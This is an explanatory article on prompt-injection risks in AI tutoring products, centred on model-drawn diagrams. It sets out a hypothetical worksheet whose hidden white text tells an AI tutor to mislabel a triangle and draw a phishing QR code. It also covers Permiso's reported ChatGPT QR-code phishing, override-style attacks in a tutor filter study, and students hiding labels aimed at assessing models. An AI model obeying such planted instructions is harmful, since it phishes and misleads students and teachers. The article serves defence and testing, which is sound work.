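| An unusual fixed figure | SVG from the model, checked against the question and displayed in image mode |
| A flowchart or tree | Mermaid from the model, converted with strict settings and displayed as an image |
| A complicated graph | Plotting code from the model, run on an isolated server that returns a PNG |
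| A figure for students to mark or annotate | A static image beneath the company's own drawing tool |
| A common figure for students to manipulate | An interactive component written and tested by the company |
| An unusual figure for students to manipulate | HTML from the model in a tightly restricted sandboxed frame |

BoilerSketch's separate call for the diagram would work with any of the designs in which the model draws. It gives the server one block of code to check and convert, apart from the explanation. Sending the drawing call only the details the diagram needs would be safer still. For example, a model can draw a triangle from three side lengths without seeing the student's name or the rest of an uploaded worksheet, and if it never receives the name, it can't include it in an image address.

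A product for children should rarely use the option in the last row of the table. A company that offers it needs the frame permissions and CSP that would have stopped the attacks on ChatGPT's previews, and a way to test the maths at every slider setting. If it can't provide both, it can show a few fixed pictures or explain the idea in words.

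## What an injected diagram can still do to a student

Image mode stops the test diagram's script, event handler, outside image and link, even when an attacker has manipulated the model into writing all four. It still shows every shape and word. If image mode works perfectly, an attacker can harm the student only by showing a picture that the student believes.

### A hypothetical worksheet

Suppose a student downloads a geometry worksheet from a site where people share revision material. One question gives the shorter sides of a right triangle as 3 and 4 and asks for the longest. Whoever posted the worksheet also added a paragraph in white type, instructing any AI tutor that reads the file to label the longest side 6 and draw a QR code beneath the triangle, with the caption "Scan to sign in and see the full solution". The paragraph lists the black squares that make up the code, which links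 to a copy of the tutoring site's login page.

The student uploads the worksheet and asks for help. Suppose also that the attacker tried the older tricks, in case the site displays diagrams as live markup:

| Step in the attack | Does image mode stop it? |
|---|---|
| The server extracts the worksheet's text, including the white type | No, because nothing has reached the browser |
| The model follows the hidden instructions and writes the SVG | No, for the same reason |
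| A script in the SVG tries to read the student's account | Yes |
| An outside image tries to send the student's name to the attacker | Yes |
| A link over the QR code waits for a click | Yes |
| The picture shows a 6 on the longest side | No, because a label is ordinary text |
| The picture shows the QR code and its caption | No, because the code is ordinary squares |
| The student scans the code and a phone opens the fake login page | No, because the phone is a separate device |
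| The student types a password into that page | No, because the attacker runs it |

The attack could still fail if the model ignores the white text or the student doesn't scan the code. Errors in copying the squares are probably a smaller obstacle, because QR codes contain spare information that lets a phone read them with some squares wrong or missing. The attacker could also supply the code as a small PNG inside the SVG, since image mode allows embedded files.

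An attacker would gain very little from the false label. A tutor is far more likely to label a triangle wrongly by accident, as diagram tests have shown. But an attacker can choose the error, and in other subjects it could injure somebody. A diagram could swap two wires in a plug, or show a student adding water to concentrated acid when the safe order is to add the acid to the water.

### Why a QR code is worse than a link

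Researchers at the security company Permiso got ChatGPT to display a phishing QR code in 2026. *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May, describes how they added instructions to a GitHub project page and used Firefox's menu to have ChatGPT summarize it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, then added a fake notice about a new device on the user's account. The notice contained a link in one version and a QR code in another. Both versions also worked on an ordinary web page that the researchers hosted.

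A student can hover over a link on a computer to see its address, the browser can block known phishing sites, and a password manager won't recognize the fake domain. A QR code bypasses these checks because the address appears only on the phone, after the scan. At school, it may also bypass the web filter on the student's laptop, since the phone can use mobile data.

Permiso showed that ChatGPT would display the QR code, but didn't measure how many people would scan it and reports no real victims. The code was a Markdown image loaded from the researchers' server. Image mode would block such a request inside an SVG, and a strict CSP would block it elsewhere in the reply. Neither would stop a QR code drawn as squares, because the browser doesn't have to fetch anything to display it.

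A QR code could also leak data. If the tutor can run a program that generates QR codes, an injected instruction could make it put the student's name in the web address the code opens, and scanning the code would send the name to the attacker. Adam Logue's login button in Copilot used the same idea, but here the student scans a code with a phone instead of clicking a button. The ready-made code on the worksheet can't leak the student's name this way because the attacker made it before knowing who would upload the file.

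### Filtering instructions before the tutor reads them

Since image mode acts too late to prevent steering, a company may want to catch the instructions before the model reads them. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, Maiorano (2026) measured how well several filters do this for a programming tutor. The test set had 369 attacks and 111 legitimate questions, in English and Brazilian Portuguese. The attackers were imaginary students who wanted complete solutions. Some ordered the tutor to ignore its instructions, gave it a new role or asked for its hidden prompt. Others disguised the request as a formatting task, encoded it or worked up to it gradually.

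Maiorano's own defence has four layers. The first compares the question with 30 patterns of suspicious wording. Another puts markers around the student's code and blocks attempts to break out of them. A third checks that the model's output has the expected structure and contains no obvious web attack, and the last watches for students who keep rephrasing a blocked request. The study compared these layers with Prompt Guard, a small detection model from Meta, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia that here used GPT-4.1 to check each question:

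| Defence | Attacks caught | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording patterns alone | 30% | 0% | 0.03 milliseconds |
| All four layers | 54% | 0% | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Prompt Guard, default threshold | 62% | 3.6% | 74 milliseconds |
| Prompt Guard, slightly higher threshold | 59% | 0% | 74 milliseconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced setting | 100% | 16.2% | 1.5 seconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive setting | 98% | 0% | About 1.7 seconds |

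False alarms matter in teaching because each one denies help to a student who asked a fair question. NeMo's balanced setting would refuse about one legitimate question in six. Maiorano favours the four layers for their speed, but Prompt Guard caught slightly more attacks with no false alarms, and no student would notice a delay of 74 milliseconds. NeMo's permissive setting did much better still, and would suit a company that can accept the delay and pay about $12.50 per thousand questions. Because the test included only 111 legitimate questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.7% even for a tool that raised no false alarms.

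The four layers missed 74% of attacks in Portuguese, compared with 25% in English. However, the attacks they missed did no harm in the test. When Maiorano sent all 171 to a tutor based on GPT-4.1, the model provider's own filter rejected 71 and the tutor refused the rest. This suggests that many of the attacks were weak, so a high catch rate against them is little evidence that the layers would stop a determined attacker.

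The study didn't test diagrams and excluded instructions hidden in documents, so it doesn't cover the worksheet attack. Maiorano reasons that tutors mostly handle questions students have written themselves, and plans to test documents later. The output check would probably catch the test diagram's script and event handler, because it searches for both, but a 6, a caption or a few hundred squares shouldn't trigger it.

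### When the diagram goes back to the model

A chat product usually sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message. If the student asks a follow-up question about the triangle, the model may therefore receive its own diagram again. It matters whether the server sends the SVG source or a picture, because the source can contain text that the student never saw:

| Text in the diagram | Visible to the student | In the source | In the picture |
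|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A comment or metadata | No | Yes | No |
| Fully transparent text, or text beyond the edge of the drawing | No | Yes | No |
| Very faint text | Probably not | Yes | Yes, though the model may miss it |

If the model copies an injected instruction from a worksheet into a comment in the SVG, the instruction can stay in the conversation after the worksheet has dropped out of it. A student could also save the SVG and give it to a classmate, whose tutor would then read the comment. Downloading the diagram as a PNG avoids passing on the comment, as well as the problems with opening a saved SVG.

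In the closest experiment, described in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) hid instructions in 140 web pages and asked two small open models to summarize them, using both the HTML source and the visible text. The hidden instruction changed the summary in 29% of cases with Llama 4 Scout and 16% with Gemma 9B IT. In one case, an instruction in the page's metadata made the model summarize customer reviews in the voice of a pirate. Every successful instruction was hidden in metadata, comments, transparent text or scripts. SVG has equivalents for all of these, but the experiment didn't test SVG, and stronger models may resist instructions this simple.

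Sending the model a picture removes the hidden text but makes the diagram harder to read accurately. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) gave 23 children a spoken tutor that watched their screens as they programmed in Scratch. The tutor failed to address errors in the children's programs in 61.5% of 603 relevant turns, compared with 15.7% in the researchers' own trial with planted errors. Classroom noise and short questions may explain part of the difference, and the tutor used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. Even so, a tutor that sees only pixels may overlook a 6 on the longest side.

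A company can avoid both problems by sending the model a short record, such as "right triangle, sides 3, 4 and 5", instead of the diagram. This would also suit interactive figures such as Khan Academy's, where the model needs information about what the student has moved. If the model receives only a pair of coordinates, that input can't contain an instruction.

### Turning the worksheet into a picture

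Models can read text in pictures, but they seem less likely to follow instructions written there. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and the other in an image, such as to answer in French and to answer in German. Given only one instruction, the models followed it almost perfectly in either form. When the two conflicted, they were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text, depending on the model. The researchers' explanation is that developers train models to follow instructions mainly with text, and use images mostly as something to describe.

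They turned this difference into a defence called Pictionary. Before the model reads an untrusted document, the server converts the document's text into a picture of black letters on a white background. The user's question and the company's instructions stay as text. The server doesn't have to detect the attack or change the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, the user supplies a document and asks questions about it, while a hidden instruction tries to make the model use a tool, for example to transfer money. In AgentDojo, the model carries out longer tasks in banking, office work, travel and Slack, and the instruction arrives in something that one of its tools has retrieved. They first used seven fixed attack templates. For six of the models, they then pooled attacks from three adaptive methods: a program that learned effective endings for an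 attack, an AI agent that rewrote whole attacks after each failure, and seven human experts who spent 144 hours on it. A banking task counted as compromised if any attack in the pool succeeded. The table gives the attack success rate with the document as text, then as a picture:

| Model | DirectInject | AgentDojo | Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 14% → 12% |
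| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 0% | 2% → 1% | 98% → 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 19% → 17% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% → 0% | 29% → 8% | 83% → 31% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14% → 0% | 15% → 0% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80% → 7% | 51% → 12% | 78% → 40% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96% → 59% | 61% → 22% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 64% | 32% → 24% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 55% | 83% → 42% | Not tested |
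| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% → 46% | 90% → 49% | 100% → 98% |

The pictures never made an attack more likely to succeed, and for some models they made it much less likely. But testing only with fixed attack templates can be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 looked almost immune on AgentDojo even without the defence, but adaptive attacks compromised 98% of the banking tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the defence made almost no difference against adaptive attacks. A company would have to test its own model with adaptive attacks before relying on the method.

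Pictionary also lowers performance when exact characters matter. On tasks that required editing real software, success fell by 9 to 10 percentage points for two of the three models tested, because one misread character can spoil an edit. Maths worksheets have a similar problem, since a misread exponent or minus sign changes the question. The protection may also weaken as developers train models to work from screenshots. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models to follow harmless instructions in pictures, attacks through pictures succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

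Pictionary is easy to confuse with image mode because both replace something with a picture. Pictionary changes what the model reads, which might stop the tutor from obeying instructions in the worksheet. If the tutor does obey them, image mode protects the student's account by changing how the browser treats the model's output. A product can use both, but neither would check whether the triangle's longest side is 5.

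Pictionary wouldn't remove the white text from the worksheet, because it converts the extracted text into black letters. The hidden paragraph would be as clear to the model as the questions. A company could instead give the model only an image of the page as the student sees it, in its original colours. Pure white letters on a white page would then disappear, although very pale grey ones might not.

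If the upload is already an image, Pictionary has nothing to convert, and the researchers don't claim that it offers protection in that case. Khan Academy says Khanmigo accepts only PNG and JPEG images, which a student can add from a file, a camera or a web address. This rules out worksheets with white text that a server could extract, but an image can still contain an instruction in small or faint print that a student overlooks.

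### Students as attackers, adults as readers

Students have their own reasons to manipulate a tutor. Common Sense Media's review *Khanmigo* (2024) found that persistent requests often got a more complete answer than the tutor was supposed to give. Students can also try to get the answer through a diagram. A tutor that refuses to give the length of the longest side may still label it 5 in a drawing, and a filter that checks only the prose would miss it.

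A student can also aim a diagram at whoever reads the chat later. On Khanmigo, the student can easily predict who that will be. Every child learns that parents and, where relevant, teachers and school administrators can view their chat history, according to Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?* Teachers open a student's past conversations from the class roster (Khan Academy, *How do I view my students' Khanmigo chat history?*), and parents open them from their dashboard (Khan Academy, *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?*).

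Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* explains that the moderation system also emails an adult when it flags a conversation. For schoolwork, the email goes to the teacher who set the assignment. Otherwise, it goes to the main teacher of each of the student's synced classes. In serious cases, designated administrators may also get an email, with a link that Khan Academy says opens the full conversation.

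This access helps protect children, and somebody may notice a strange diagram. But it also lets a hostile user reach people with more powerful accounts, as in Quarkslab's attack. In a product that saves its diagrams, the student could ask for a picture of a QR code captioned "Teachers: sign in to review this flagged chat", then write something that triggers the alert. Image mode would prevent stored XSS in the teacher's browser but would still show the QR code. Khan Academy's help pages don't describe how Khanmigo's generated diagrams appear in saved chats, so this is a risk to test for in any such product, not a known flaw in Khanmigo.

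A model may also read the diagram. Khan Academy says that Khanmigo's Summarize Student Chat History tool shows teachers the topics a student has discussed. In November 2026, EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* discussed using AI to assess students' conversations with chatbots. A student who expects this could ask the tutor for a diagram with a transparent label stating that the student has mastered fractions. If the assessing model receives the SVG source, it reads the label, which the teacher can't see in the picture. Summarizing is also the task in which Verma and Yadav found that hidden text worked.

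An adult who finds a false diagram may not have the evidence to work out what caused it. Khan Academy never stores uploaded images, and the chat history keeps only a placeholder with a short AI-written description. If the moderation system flags an image, the adult receives a longer description but still not the image. This protects children's privacy, but it also means a parent can't check the worksheet that led to the diagram for small print. The description might omit the small print or even be influenced by it.

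### Why a child may believe the picture

Jacobs and colleagues showed the children in their Scratch study a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong. After about 45 minutes with a tutor that had often missed their errors, nine of the 23 still believed its answers were always correct. The sample was small, and the tutor's humanlike voice may have contributed to the result.

Other studies suggest that how an answer is presented affects trust. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) describes earlier research in which children believed ChatGPT's wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical. Children were also more likely to trust AI too much on unfamiliar subjects, which is when they most need a tutor. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, add that learners often miss errors because they are mentally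 overloaded or want to finish quickly. A platform's reputation may matter too. Common Sense Media warned that Khan Academy's reputation for reliable lessons makes people less likely to check Khanmigo's answers, however many reminders they see.

None of this research tested whether children trust a tutor's picture more than its words. They might, because a neat diagram looks finished and resembles the ones in textbooks, which adults have checked. But students can sometimes see the mistake in a picture, as when a side labelled 6 looks too short beside sides labelled 3 and 4. They may ignore that clue, since they learn to trust the label over the drawing from the many exam papers marked "not to scale".

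An experiment could settle this without an attack. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, Li's team built a statistics chatbot with deliberate errors to find out which ones learners noticed. Researchers could do the same with geometry, putting the false 6 in a sentence for some students and in a diagram for others.

### A defence for each risk

A tutoring company doesn't have to wait for that experiment, because ordinary software can check much of what a diagram shows:

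| Risk | Main defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The picture contains private details | Give the drawing model only the values it needs | Details in the rest of the reply |
| The picture asks for a password | Check the visible text against a list of expected labels | A false label that looks normal |
| The picture sends the student to a fake site | Scan it for QR codes and written addresses | Codes that the scanner can't read but a phone can |
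| The geometry is false | Calculate the figure from trusted values | Figures for which the company has no rule |
| Hidden text steers the next model | Send a short record, not the SVG source | Visible text, if the model also receives the picture |
| Something else misleads the student | Let students and adults report it | Anything that nobody notices |

Limiting the drawing model's data protects the student's name and can also keep injected content out of the diagram. In the worksheet attack, one model could read the question and pass on only the shape and the two side lengths, which the server would check before sending them to a second model to draw. The QR code and its caption don't fit in those fields, so the second model would never receive them. The first model could still pass on the wrong numbers or put a link in its explanation.

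A text check should use the rendered picture, because an attacker can draw letters as shapes that don't appear as text in the SVG code. The server can convert the SVG to a PNG, run text recognition on it and accept only the labels a triangle needs, which are a few numbers, letters and units. As with sanitizers, an allowlist is safer than a list of suspicious words. The product should then display that PNG instead of the SVG, whose animations or dark-mode styles could change the picture after the check.

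The company can run the same PNG through an ordinary QR code reader. Hardly any maths diagram needs a QR code, so the company can reject every diagram that contains one, without deciding whether the code's address is safe. It should also check the other images in the reply and show the real destination of any link in the text. Permiso complained that ChatGPT displayed the attacker's links without any sign of where they came from.

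The software needs to check a figure against values that the attacker can't change. If it takes all three lengths from the worksheet, it may confirm that the drawing matches a false answer. The values should come from the company's own questions or from what the student types, and the software should calculate the answer itself. For an uploaded question, the tutor can show the numbers it has read and ask the student to confirm them.

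Warnings have a smaller role. Jacobs's video didn't persuade every child, and *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) points out that children who trust AI too little may miss out on help. A specific rule is easier to follow than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. The product could tell students that its diagrams never contain QR codes or password requests, provided its checks ensure this.

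Students can already report a problem through the Khanmigo feedback widget that Carter describes, but a thumbs-down or a comment that the triangle looked strange won't give an engineer enough detail to reproduce it. With the student's agreement, the report could also save the diagram's source, the picture as displayed and the uploaded file for a short time. Even the security company Permiso didn't include enough detail to reproduce the QR code attack in its first report, so OpenAI rejected the report. OpenAI marked a fuller version as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of a flaw that somebody else had reported.
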